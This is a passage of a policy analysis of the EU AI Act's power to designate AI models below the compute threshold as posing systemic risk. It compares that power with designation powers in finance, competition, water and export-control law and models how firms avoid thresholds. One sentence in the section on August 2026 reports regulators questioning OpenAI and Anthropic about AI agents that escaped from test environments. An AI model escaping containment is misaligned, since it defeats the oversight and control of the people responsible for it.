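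A designation has no expiry date. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The release of much stronger models by other developers might qualify, because the legal test compares a model with others. The Commission can refuse to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

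The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, normally within two months. The duties continue during the case unless the judges suspend them. No developer has brought such a case, so nobody knows how closely the court would examine the Commission's technical judgement. The Act gives campaigners and rival companies no right to demand that the Commission designate a model.

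### Changing the threshold for everyone

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the compute threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It changes the rule for every developer, whereas a designation applies to one model. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover one efficient model, the new threshold would also cover weaker models trained with as much compute.

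The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising it to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, because the present figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year. The threshold will miss some models, which they accept partly because the Commission can designate those models itself.

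Raising the threshold would make the designation power more important. Models between the old threshold and the new one, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission would have to designate any it still considered dangerous and prove its case each time.

The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act, and could do so to add a benchmark score to criterion (e). This would make designations easier to predict without changing the compute threshold.

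### DeepSeek-V3 at a third of the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, shows how capable a model below the threshold can be. The guidelines offer a standard approximation for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

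6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is the right one, because the guidelines count operations the hardware performs, and parameters that sit idle need none.

The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours. With a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and the 50% utilisation that the guidelines use in their examples, the result is 5.0 × 10^24 operations. This is about 1.5 times the first estimate, close to the average ratio of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods. Both estimates put V3 well below the threshold, but for a model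 near 10^25 the choice of method could decide whether the presumption applied.

### Applying the criteria to two models

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is a more recent example. Moonshot made it by training an earlier model, K2, on roughly as much data again. The formula gives about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting the later stages of training.

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 |
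|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion in use per token | About 1 trillion, 32 billion in use per token |
| Data | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 30 trillion tokens |
| Compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Input and output | Text | Text, images and video in; text out |
| Capabilities | Close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by DeepSeek's own tests | Near the leading models of the time on tests of tool use; can direct up to 100 helper agents at once |
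| Business and end users | Hard to count, because anyone can download the model | Hard to count, for the same reason |

The case for designating V3 would have been fairly good in early 2025. V3 was close to two leading American models in capability, and R1, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, followed within weeks. But OpenAI's o1 was already better than V3 at hard reasoning problems, so DeepSeek could have argued that V3 did not match the most advanced models. By December 2026, V3 clearly did not match them, and the Commission would have had to base a designation on its reach.

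K2.5 would have been a stronger candidate in early 2026 because of its autonomy and tool use. Newer models have since overtaken it as well. An efficient model may match the leading models for only a few months, so the Commission has to act quickly if it wants to designate one on the basis of capability. This is a problem because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out. Society may have better defences by then, but the criteria in Annex XIII don't cover them.

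The transition rules cause another difficulty because they give developers until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. V3 qualifies for this extra time. Moonshot could argue that K2.5 does too, because it released K2 in July 2025 and the guidelines generally treat a developer's later versions as the same model. If so, a designation today might have no legal effect for months.

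### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the best available metric for choosing which models regulators should examine further, because it tracks capability and regulators can measure it. The Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-authored, still considers compute the best measure available before release but finds that its link with capability has weakened. The guidelines handle each of the main causes of this weakening differently.

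**Distillation** trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "parent" model. Suppose a parent with 200 billion parameters was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the parent generated. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the parent's tokens takes another 4 × 10^23. The guidelines count both, for a total of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. They don't count the parent's own training, although much of the student's ability comes from it. If the developer makes the generated text public, the compute used to generate it isn't counted either.

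**Reinforcement learning** has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. It can add a lot of ability with little compute. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it used about 20% of its compute on the stages after basic training. If V3's training was the other 80%, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

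The guidelines count the compute used to update the model and, on a natural reading, to generate its attempts, including discarded ones. Generating attempts can take a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train separate models that score the attempts.

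**Inference-time computation** is the computation a model uses to answer a question after it has been trained. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it would get wrong in a few seconds. None of this compute counts toward the threshold, because the Act counts only compute used before deployment for activities meant to improve the model. Two copies of the same model therefore have the same training compute, even if one is given a thousand times longer to answer.

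A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it has no duty to notify the Commission under the guidelines. The original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the developer if the change had greatly increased the model's abilities or risks, and then designate the model.

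The count can also overstate capability. When a developer merges two models by combining their parameters, the compute used for both is added together under the guidelines. Merging two models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would produce one at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which might be little better than either.

These problems strengthen the case for a designation power. Compute still has some use as a measure, because training a leading model takes a lot of it. But a threshold that ignores inference-time compute and most of the compute used in distillation will miss more models as developers rely more on those methods.

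### What changed in August 2026

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Euronews reported the end of that period in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing a request for information. A designation before August 2026 would have created duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

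There is no public record that the Commission had designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026, or that the scientific panel had issued a qualified alert. The EU designated ChatGPT in August, but under the Digital Services Act, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026. Since October, the experts have helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from test environments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes. A designation would not help much in these cases, since both companies' leading models were almost certainly trained with more than 10^25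 FLOP and are already in the tier.

The lack of designations is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is neglecting the power. However, the Commission has few people to use it. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size could easily spend all its time on the companies that have notified their models and never search for others.

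### Vague criteria and little checking

Developers' complaints about uncertainty have mostly concerned the rules for AI models as a whole. Meta, for example, refused in July 2025 to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, citing legal uncertainties for developers. The same complaint could be made about Annex XIII, because a developer whose model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP can calculate all its own figures and still not know whether the Commission will consider the model "equivalent" to the most advanced ones.

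Erben and colleagues describe a related risk for developers. A company might plan a release assuming that a new training method doesn't count toward the threshold, and the regulator might then change the definition during training. They therefore want a definition that is stable but also broad enough to cover methods not yet invented. A designation power makes it less important for the definition to anticipate every method, because the Commission can deal with an unexpected method in one model without changing how compute is counted for every developer.

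Campaign groups are more worried about weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures.

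The two complaints are compatible. The Commission could publish a benchmark level above which it would normally open a review, and then test every widely used model against it. Developers would know roughly whether to expect a review, and the Commission would have a way to find candidates, since no one has to notify it of a model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar check to catch false declarations, in which regulators would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That check would also find models that were reported accurately and are simply efficient, which are the models the designation power is meant for.

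### No such power in California or New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. No official can extend the law to a model or developer below these thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should change the definitions. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3% of the compute in California's threshold, so only a new law could extend the rules to it.

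SB 53 counts modifications more strictly than the EU guidelines. A developer that builds on an existing model must add the compute used for the original to its own. If the original used 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the modified model is over the threshold, even though the second company used less than a third of the original's compute.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and has no comparable designation power. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 automatically covered smaller models distilled from a covered model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later brought the law closer to California's, including by adopting its $500 million revenue test. A distillation rule is easier to predict than a designation, but it covers only the technique that legislators anticipated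 and would exclude a model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning or longer thinking time.

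## Whether designation powers deter threshold avoidance

A developer that trains a model just below the EU's threshold risks having it designated anyway, whereas no official in California can extend that state's law to a model below its threshold. The risk of designation may change what the developer builds, depending on how likely and how quick designation would be and how much it would cost the developer.

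### When avoidance pays

Suppose a firm saves *S* by staying below a threshold and pays *c* to do so, for example in lost sales. With probability *q* the regulator designates it anyway. The firm then loses *S* and pays an added penalty *F*. On average, avoidance pays if

(1 − *q*)*S* − *qF* − *c* > 0,

so the break-even probability is

*q* = (*S* − *c*) / (*S* + *F*).

With *S* = 100, *c* = 20 and no penalty, the regulator would have to designate more than 80% of avoiders to make avoidance unprofitable. A penalty of 100 lowers that figure to 40%.

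Delay raises it, because the firm keeps whatever it saved before the decision. If the firm has already collected a share *k* of its savings by then, it loses only the rest, and the break-even probability becomes

*q* = (*S* − *c*) / ((1 − *k*)*S* + *F*).

The table assumes that the savings of 100 arrive evenly over ten years.

| Delay before designation | Break-even *q*, no penalty | Break-even *q*, penalty of 100 |
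|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 5 years | Avoidance always pays | 0.53 |

After two years the firm has saved 20, which covers the cost of avoidance. If designation comes later than that, even the certainty of being designated would not deter the firm unless there was also a penalty.

The formula treats *c* as money the firm can't recover, like the cost of building a smaller barn. But the lender at €9.9 billion can start growing again as soon as the regulator designates it. If there is no penalty, it ends up roughly where it would have been had it crossed the threshold at the start, so any chance of escaping designation makes staying below the threshold worthwhile. Only a penalty can deter a lender in this position.

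### What uncertainty does to a firm's choices

The model assumes that the firm knows *q*, which it usually doesn't. The firm has to choose its size or funding while guessing how an official will later judge it.

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), shows that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead firms to do too little or too much to comply. The chance of escaping liability weakens a firm's reason to be careful. But extra care also lowers the chance of being held liable, and the firm can gain more from that than everyone else gains from the reduced harm.

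Designation is close to their case of a fixed fine, since a designated firm bears much the same burden whether it is slightly or extremely risky. What counts is how far the firm's own choices change the probability. Suppose designation would cost a lender 200 in lost savings and penalties, and replacing some overnight borrowing with longer loans would cost it 5:

- If the switch cuts the chance of designation from 30% to 25%, it is worth 10 to the lender. The lender makes the switch even if it spares the public only 3 in expected harm, which is too much caution.
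- If the switch cuts the chance from 30% to 29%, it is worth 2. The lender won't make it even if it would spare the public 8, which is too little.

A regulator that designated a third of all lenders at random would worry every lender and give none of them a reason to borrow more safely. Designation has much the same effect if companies can't work out what the regulator is looking for. White (2016), in *Too Big for Administrative Law?*, writes of the "fog" of systemic risk. Companies facing that uncertainty may not know which changes would help them. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that uncertainty harms firms when regulators concentrate on those that deviate most from the law. Some of that harm also falls on firms that never tried to avoid a threshold.

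The theory of tax avoidance gives the best reason to accept some uncertainty. Kaplow favours standards for rare cases, but David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that avoidance changes which cases are rare. A tax rule may produce the wrong result for an odd transaction that nobody has a business reason to make. The error does no harm until advisers notice it and sell the transaction to thousands of clients. Legislators then patch the rule, and advisers look for the next gap. A general anti-abuse standard lets officials handle odd cases while the rule stays simple.

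The same reasoning applies to size thresholds. There may be only one or two risky lenders at €9.9 billion when a law passes, and many more once lenders start aiming for that size. According to Levmore's *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, Weisbach emphasizes that the government can use anti-abuse rules against a taxpayer, but a taxpayer can't use them to escape a rule that fits badly. Designation powers are also one-way, so a harmless lender at €10.1 billion can't use one to leave the tier.

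### Regulation by threat

Some powers may work mainly because firms fear them. In *Regulation by Threat* (2017), Schwarcz and Zaring argue that this is true of FSOC's power under section 113. In their account, FSOC designates a few companies to warn others away from risky strategies. If the threat of designation works, FSOC will seldom have to use it. They argue that the power also pressures other regulators, who may lose authority to the Federal Reserve if they supervise a risky company badly. Schwarcz and Zaring think FSOC could never identify dangerous companies accurately, which its critics tend to assume is the purpose of section 113.

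The threat of designation deters firms only if designation hurts them, and there is good evidence that it does. MetLife's shares rose about 5% when the court released its ruling overturning the company's designation, and Prudential's rose 1.6%. GE Capital cut its assets from $549 billion to $265 billion and largely stopped relying on short-term funding. MetLife announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, partly in the hope of shedding its designation. The share prices suggest that a competitor of GE was wrong to argue in court that designation helps a company by signalling that the government won't let it fail. If designation did help, firms would have no reason to avoid it.

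All this shows that designated companies wanted to escape designation. It is weaker evidence about companies that FSOC never designated, which are the ones the threat of designation is meant to influence. Schwarcz and Zaring also cite AIG, but that example is doubtful because AIG's sales to MetLife included a large foreign life insurer that changed hands in 2010, before FSOC had designated any company. They also credit the threat with prompting new federal rules for money market funds and reforms in state insurance regulation. That is plausible, but the collapse of a large money market fund in 2008 had already given regulators a reason to act.

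Their argument is mostly about severe risk rather than firms close to a threshold. They accept that such firms have to guess what FSOC wants, but consider this a secondary problem so long as no company becomes as dangerous as Lehman Brothers was. A designation power could prevent that degree of danger and still leave dozens of lenders staying just below a threshold, at €9.9 billion.

"Shadow insurance" is one example of avoidance that a flexible test can catch. An insurer passes obligations to a lightly regulated company in its own group, often backed by a short-term bank guarantee. The insurer's own accounts look safer, but the group may still have to repay the bank if the guarantee is called. FSOC cited these deals, which no asset threshold would have revealed, when it designated AIG, Prudential and MetLife.

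The law professor Christina Skinner objected that the consequences of designation are so drastic that a company might try to avoid it in another way, by finding a friendlier regulator and then telling FSOC that it was already well supervised. Schwarcz and Zaring reply that FSOC can designate a nonbank company regardless of who regulates it, and that FSOC rejected this defence when MetLife made it. Their reply was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because the 2026 proposal would have FSOC turn to existing regulators before it considers designation, which would make a friendly regulator more useful.

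A different criticism, published by the Mercatus Center, is that FSOC uses designation to shift risk management from companies and state regulators to federal regulators, when it should encourage companies to manage risk themselves. GE Capital is a fair counterexample, since it reduced its own risks to escape federal supervision.

A harder problem is that the threat of designation depends on who holds office. The Center for American Progress observed that FSOC was designed on the assumption that regulators committed to its mission would always be in place, and argued that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's tenure had disproved this. Berner, Schoenholtz and White warned that FSOC's planned retreat from supervising large nonbanks would remove a deterrent to excessive risk-taking. In the model, *q* can fall close to zero after an election without any change in the law, and a company planning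 ten years ahead may reasonably expect at least one council in that time to designate no one.

### Evidence from tax

Tax law offers the closest thing to a direct test. A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority deny the benefit of a transaction that follows the letter of the law but has no substantial purpose except to save tax. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies before and after their countries enacted or strengthened such a rule, using other companies as a control group. Tax avoidance fell after the change, and it fell most among companies that had avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

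An early draft, *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2020), estimated that companies' effective tax rates (tax as a share of reported profit) rose by at least two percentage points under such a rule, or at least €2 million more tax a year for a company with €100 million in profit. Companies whose past avoidance had been below their country's median showed no significant change, as one would expect if the rule mainly deters companies that avoid more tax. The increase remained, though slightly smaller, after Cowx and Kerr accounted for several other anti-avoidance rules. Companies' tax rates also varied less from year to year, so a vague power need not make outcomes more erratic, though this result was weaker in some alternative analyses.

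Studies of single countries are less able to isolate the effect of a general anti-avoidance rule. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) found that avoidance fell among 517 Chinese companies after China introduced such a rule in 2008. But China tightened and consolidated its tax law at the same time, and the paper attributes the fall to both the rule and the wider legislation.

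The 2020 draft also lists reasons why such a rule might have little effect. Poland's constitutional court struck down the country's GAAR in 2004, the year after it took effect. In a poll by the accounting firm EY, 30% of participants did not consider the rule when managing their tax risks. Companies might even claim additional doubtful tax benefits so that they have some to give up when negotiating with the tax authority.

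Canada's experience with its general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) shows why penalties matter. Its tax authority assessed C$4.1 billion using the rule in fiscal years 2016 to 2021, according to BLG's *Canada releases consultation paper to strengthen the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2022). Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* called the rule reasonably effective. But TEI (2023), an association of corporate tax executives, understood the government to be worried that taxpayers had little to lose without a penalty. TEI itself thought a separate penalty was unnecessary. The government proposed a 25% penalty, according to Tax Natives' *GAAR changes in Canada*, and Parliament enacted it in 2024.

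US law goes further. New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) describes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax when a transaction lacks economic substance, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose it. The penalty applies regardless of fault. With *S* = 100 and *c* = 20, these penalties produce the following break-even probabilities:

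| Penalty, as a share of the tax saved | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| 20% (US, disclosed) | 0.67 |
| 25% (Canada) | 0.64 |
| 40% (US, undisclosed) | 0.57 |

These results probably overstate how much a designation power would deter avoidance. A tax authority that applies a GAAR collects the unpaid tax for earlier years, so a company gains little from delay, whereas a designation normally creates duties only from the date of the decision. The regulator also has to prove its case, while Cowx and Kerr found the largest effect where the taxpayer bore the burden of proof. Finally, a GAAR targets avoidance itself, but most designation powers require proof of risk or importance, so they wouldn't cover a clean farm that keeps 2,400 pigs to stay below a threshold.

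A few clauses in the six regimes are closer to a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Section 113(c) of Dodd-Frank and Article 13 of the DMA target evasion. Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act changes the incentives most, because it combines backdated duties with a possible fine.

### The six powers against the model

The table compares how often and how fast regulators have used each power.

| Power | Recorded use | Speed | Added penalty | Avoidance alongside it |
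|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC, section 113 | Four companies, none below the old $50 billion screen | 17 months for MetLife, from notice to designation | None | Not measured among undesignated companies |
| G-SIB judgement | Additions to the 2011 list, none to the latest two | Yearly list; higher charges start 14 months later | None | Year-end window dressing |
| DMA, Article 3(8) | Three services | Under 8 months for iPadOS, almost 13 for cloud; 6 more to comply | None | None apparent |
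| US water law | Few farms, no national count; a handful of stormwater cases | A site visit for each farm; over three years for the Charles River | Generally none for a farm's first discharge | New farms opening just below the line |
| US export letters | No public count | One day, once officials decide | None in law, but unsold stock can lose its value | Chips designed just under the limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 52(4) | None on public record | No deadline | None | None shown |

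The farms fit the model well. For a farmer who hasn't built yet, *c* is low and there is generally no penalty. Ten inspectors who each visited 50 farms a year would reach fewer than 2% of medium-sized farms annually, and only some visits would end in designation. With so little chance of being designated, a farmer clearly gains by staying below the threshold.

Export letters may also be a weak deterrent, even though BIS can act overnight and a chip maker can lose heavily. The delay in the model runs from the day avoidance begins, not from the day officials decide to act, and the A800 and the H20 each had about a year on the market before BIS restricted them. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge after the H20 letter was slightly less than its H20 sales in that quarter. Sales aren't profit, but a year of them may well have left the company ahead. The letter should still make a third such chip less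 attractive, particularly if Nvidia would have to build up a large stock before selling it.

For systemically important banks, the Basel rules keep the probability of designation, *q*, low by reserving overrides for exceptional cases. Elsewhere, a lack of staff can have the same effect. Suppose an agency can complete eight designations a year, and avoiding the threshold is worthwhile only if the chance of designation is below 40%. If ten firms are avoiding it, each faces an 80% chance, so avoidance isn't worthwhile. If 40 firms are avoiding it, the chance falls to 20%, and avoidance becomes worthwhile. The same agency with the same staff could therefore face few avoiders or many, depending on how many there were when it started. This favours using a power early, before avoidance becomes common.

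*The FSOC’s Off-Ramp for the Systemically Important Financial Firm* (2017) argues that firms outside the regulated sector take business from those inside it, partly because they have lower regulatory costs. The regulated firms then press for lighter rules so that they can compete. If regulators agree, a designation power that fails to deter avoidance can lead to weaker rules for the firms that remain regulated.

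If designating a model under the EU AI Act took as long as the iPadOS case, newer models could overtake it before the designation arrived. The DMA provides less evidence about deterrence, since neither Apple nor the cloud providers seem to have been avoiding its thresholds.

### Telling success from neglect

If *N* firms are avoiding a threshold and the regulator designates each with probability *q*, the expected number of designations is

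*N* × *q*.

The number of designations doesn't show whether a designation power deters firms from avoiding the threshold. It would be zero if the threat of designation deterred every firm, but also if 40 firms avoided the threshold and the regulator never acted. Schwarcz and Zaring note that a good threat is rarely carried out, but a lack of designations would be equally consistent with a regulator neglecting its power.

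Knowing how many reviews regulators conduct would help show whether a lack of designations reflects deterrence, because the threat of designation is credible only if regulators are reviewing firms. The designations committee of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, so deterrence is a less likely explanation for the lack of designations in those years. Without naming companies, regulators could publish how many cases they opened and how many they closed without a designation. For AI models, researchers could check whether reported training compute begins to cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, and whether the cluster shrinks after the European Commission's first designation.

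FSOC's changes to its guidance offer another way to test for deterrence. If companies fear designation, large nonbanks with fragile funding should have taken on more short-term debt after the 2019 guidance made designation harder, and less after the 2023 guidance made it easier, compared with similar companies that FSOC was never likely to designate. No study appears to have tested this. It would be difficult, because the 2019 guidance took effect just before the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply before the 2023 guidance. Companies could also have adjusted as early as November 2016, when the election made new designations less likely. FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 companies met its original screen, so even a real cluster of companies just below $50 billion in assets would be hard to distinguish from chance.

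The MetLife ruling may offer a cleaner test, since it weakened the designation power on a known date. If undesignated insurers and lenders had feared designation, their shares should have risen too, with the largest gains at the companies most like MetLife. Schwarcz and Zaring give figures only for the two designated insurers. Even a study that included undesignated companies would probably understate the effect, because the judge had already shown doubts about FSOC's case and investors had time to act on them before the ruling.

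## Predictability, fair procedure and capture across the cases

A designation power can do harm even if it deters little avoidance. It makes planning less certain for firms and gives officials discretion they may use carelessly or under pressure. The harm depends largely on procedure, which varies widely across the six regimes. Farms and stormwater have separate rows below because their procedures differ.

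| Power | Who can trigger a review | Legal test | Hearing for the firm | What the regulator must prove | Route out | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC, section 113 | FSOC | Distress or activities could threaten US financial stability | Yes, before the final vote | Enough to win two-thirds of members, including the Treasury Secretary, with rational reasons | Yearly review; release takes the same majority | The company can sue within 30 days; "arbitrary and capricious" standard |
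| G-SIB judgement | Home supervisor or another relevant authority | Global damage if the bank failed | None in the Basel process | An exceptional case, with evidence others can verify | New list each November | Only under national law |
| DMA, Article 3(8) | European Commission | Significant impact, important gateway, entrenched position | Access to the file and a written reply | All three requirements, using seven unweighted factors | Review at least every three years, or sooner if the facts change | EU General Court |
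| US water law, farms | The permit agency | Significant contributor of pollutants | None before designation; the owner can object at the permit stage | Findings from a site visit | No scheduled review | The owner can appeal against the permit |
| US water law, stormwater | The permit agency, or anyone by petition | Source helps to breach a water quality standard or adds significantly to pollution | Public comment on the permit | The same test, but with no site visit and for a whole category at once | No scheduled review | Petitioners can also sue over a refusal or a missed deadline |
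| US export letters | BIS | Unacceptable risk of a forbidden use | None | No published standard; a senior official must authorise the letter | None scheduled | Constitutional claims, or a clear breach of the statute |
| EU AI Act, Article 52(4) | European Commission, on its own initiative or after an expert alert | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | Right to be heard, in no set form | Equivalence, using seven unweighted criteria | Reassessment on request after six months, for new reasons | EU General Court |

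Section 113 and the two EU powers protect firms best. Outsiders who want a designation have few rights almost everywhere, and only the stormwater rules let a member of the public force a decision.

### The Illumina/Grail judgment

In a merger case, the EU's highest court considered what companies lose when a regulator acts below a threshold. Companies must notify a competition authority of a merger if their turnover exceeds set amounts. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young company whose product has barely reached the market, so a large company can buy a future rival without crossing any threshold.

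In September 2020 Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, announced it would buy Grail, which was developing a test to detect many cancers early. The deal met no notification threshold at EU or national level, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) explains. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer mergers to the European Commission, and the Commission sent them a letter encouraging them to refer this one. France did so, and five other national authorities joined it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The Commission took the case and eventually blocked the deal.

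The EU's General Court backed the Commission in 2022. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the court rejected Illumina's complaint about legal certainty because it found that the Commission had acted transparently and in line with its earlier practice and guidance. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 3 September 2024 and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the referrals.

*Below-Threshold Mergers* (Notowicz, Hamilton and Van der Merwe, 2024) reports that the Court considered thresholds of cardinal importance because they let companies easily work out whether an authority must review a deal, which authority, and how long it has. The Court found no basis for the Commission's view that Article 22 was meant to correct gaps in the thresholds. MLex's *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights* quotes the Court's demand for a "precise definition" of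 when companies must notify a deal and wait for approval.

The Commission lost to Illumina because lawmakers had not given it the power it claimed. The judgment does not forbid designation below a threshold, which the DMA and the AI Act expressly allow. Amazon therefore could not use the judgment to have Article 3(8) struck down, but it could argue that judges who value thresholds so highly should read an unclear word such as "gateway" narrowly. An AI developer could argue the same about "or an impact" in Article 51.

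The Court's account of certainty is also a useful test for the six powers. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP knows that the Commission could designate it, but not whether or by when it will. This uncertainty matters less than it did to Illumina, because a designation under the AI Act adds duties, while a merger authority can stop a purchase or force the buyer to undo it. Export letters are closer to the merger case, because a chip maker may have billions of dollars of inventory that it suddenly cannot sell.

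### National call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

According to the law firm Weil, the Commission turned to national "call-in" powers after losing the Illumina case. These powers let a national authority review a merger that falls below its own turnover thresholds. Because this gives the authority jurisdiction over the merger, the Commission considers that the authority may refer it under Article 22. Law360's *EU Merger Control Concerns Remain After ECJ Illumina Ruling* reports that the Commission warned that referrals were already possible in more cases than when France referred Grail. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that nine EU countries had call-in powers by June 2026 and 12 more expected to get them.

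Italy used its call-in power to review Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI startup with negligible revenues. Italian law allows a call-in if a deal may pose concrete risks to competition and meets certain other conditions, as EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Italy then referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and later approved the purchase without finding any competition concerns.

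Nvidia sued anyway on 10 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert points out that a ruling in its favour would not affect the Run:ai purchase but could limit reviews of later deals. Nvidia objects to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and argues that the Commission breached the Illumina judgment, according to the case summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that Norway and eight EU countries intervened for the Commission, while Chamber of Progress, a US technology lobby, intervened for Nvidia.

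At a hearing in March 2026, EU judges asked Nvidia why it had not challenged Italy's call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The case was still pending in June, and no judgment appears to have followed.

The judges' question points to a weakness in Nvidia's case. The Court of Justice had objected to referrals from countries that could not review the deal themselves, and Italy could. If Italian law is too vague, an Italian court is the natural place to decide that. Nvidia's complaint about certainty still has merit, because no buyer can tell from its accounts whether an authority will find a "concrete risk". The Illumina judgment may even have increased the uncertainty for buyers, who now have to guess the intentions of up to 21 national regulators instead of one in Brussels.

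A win for Nvidia would not necessarily help merging firms. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, warned that if countries could not refer the deals they call in, several authorities would review the same deal at different times.

### How much certainty published criteria restore

Gray defends call-in powers as "pro-business". Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers, many of them harmless, in the year before it introduced its power. It raised its thresholds at the same time, and about half of those mergers would escape review under the new ones. Nearly every country with a call-in power had used it on only one merger, with Italy the exception.

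Suppose a notification costs €100,000 and a call-in costs the buyer €1 million in delay and legal fees (figures invented for illustration). If 50 Irish deals a year no longer need a notification, buyers save €5 million in total, and one call-in reduces that saving to €4 million. But the buyer whose deal is called in pays ten times what a notification would have cost and could not have reliably predicted it.

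Defenders of designation powers reply that published criteria and advance guidance restore most of the certainty that these powers take from firms. That depends on whether a firm can apply the criteria to itself. Section 113 lists ten factors, and the DMA and the AI Act list seven each, all without weights. A firm can learn from these lists what the regulator will consider, but not what would be enough for designation.

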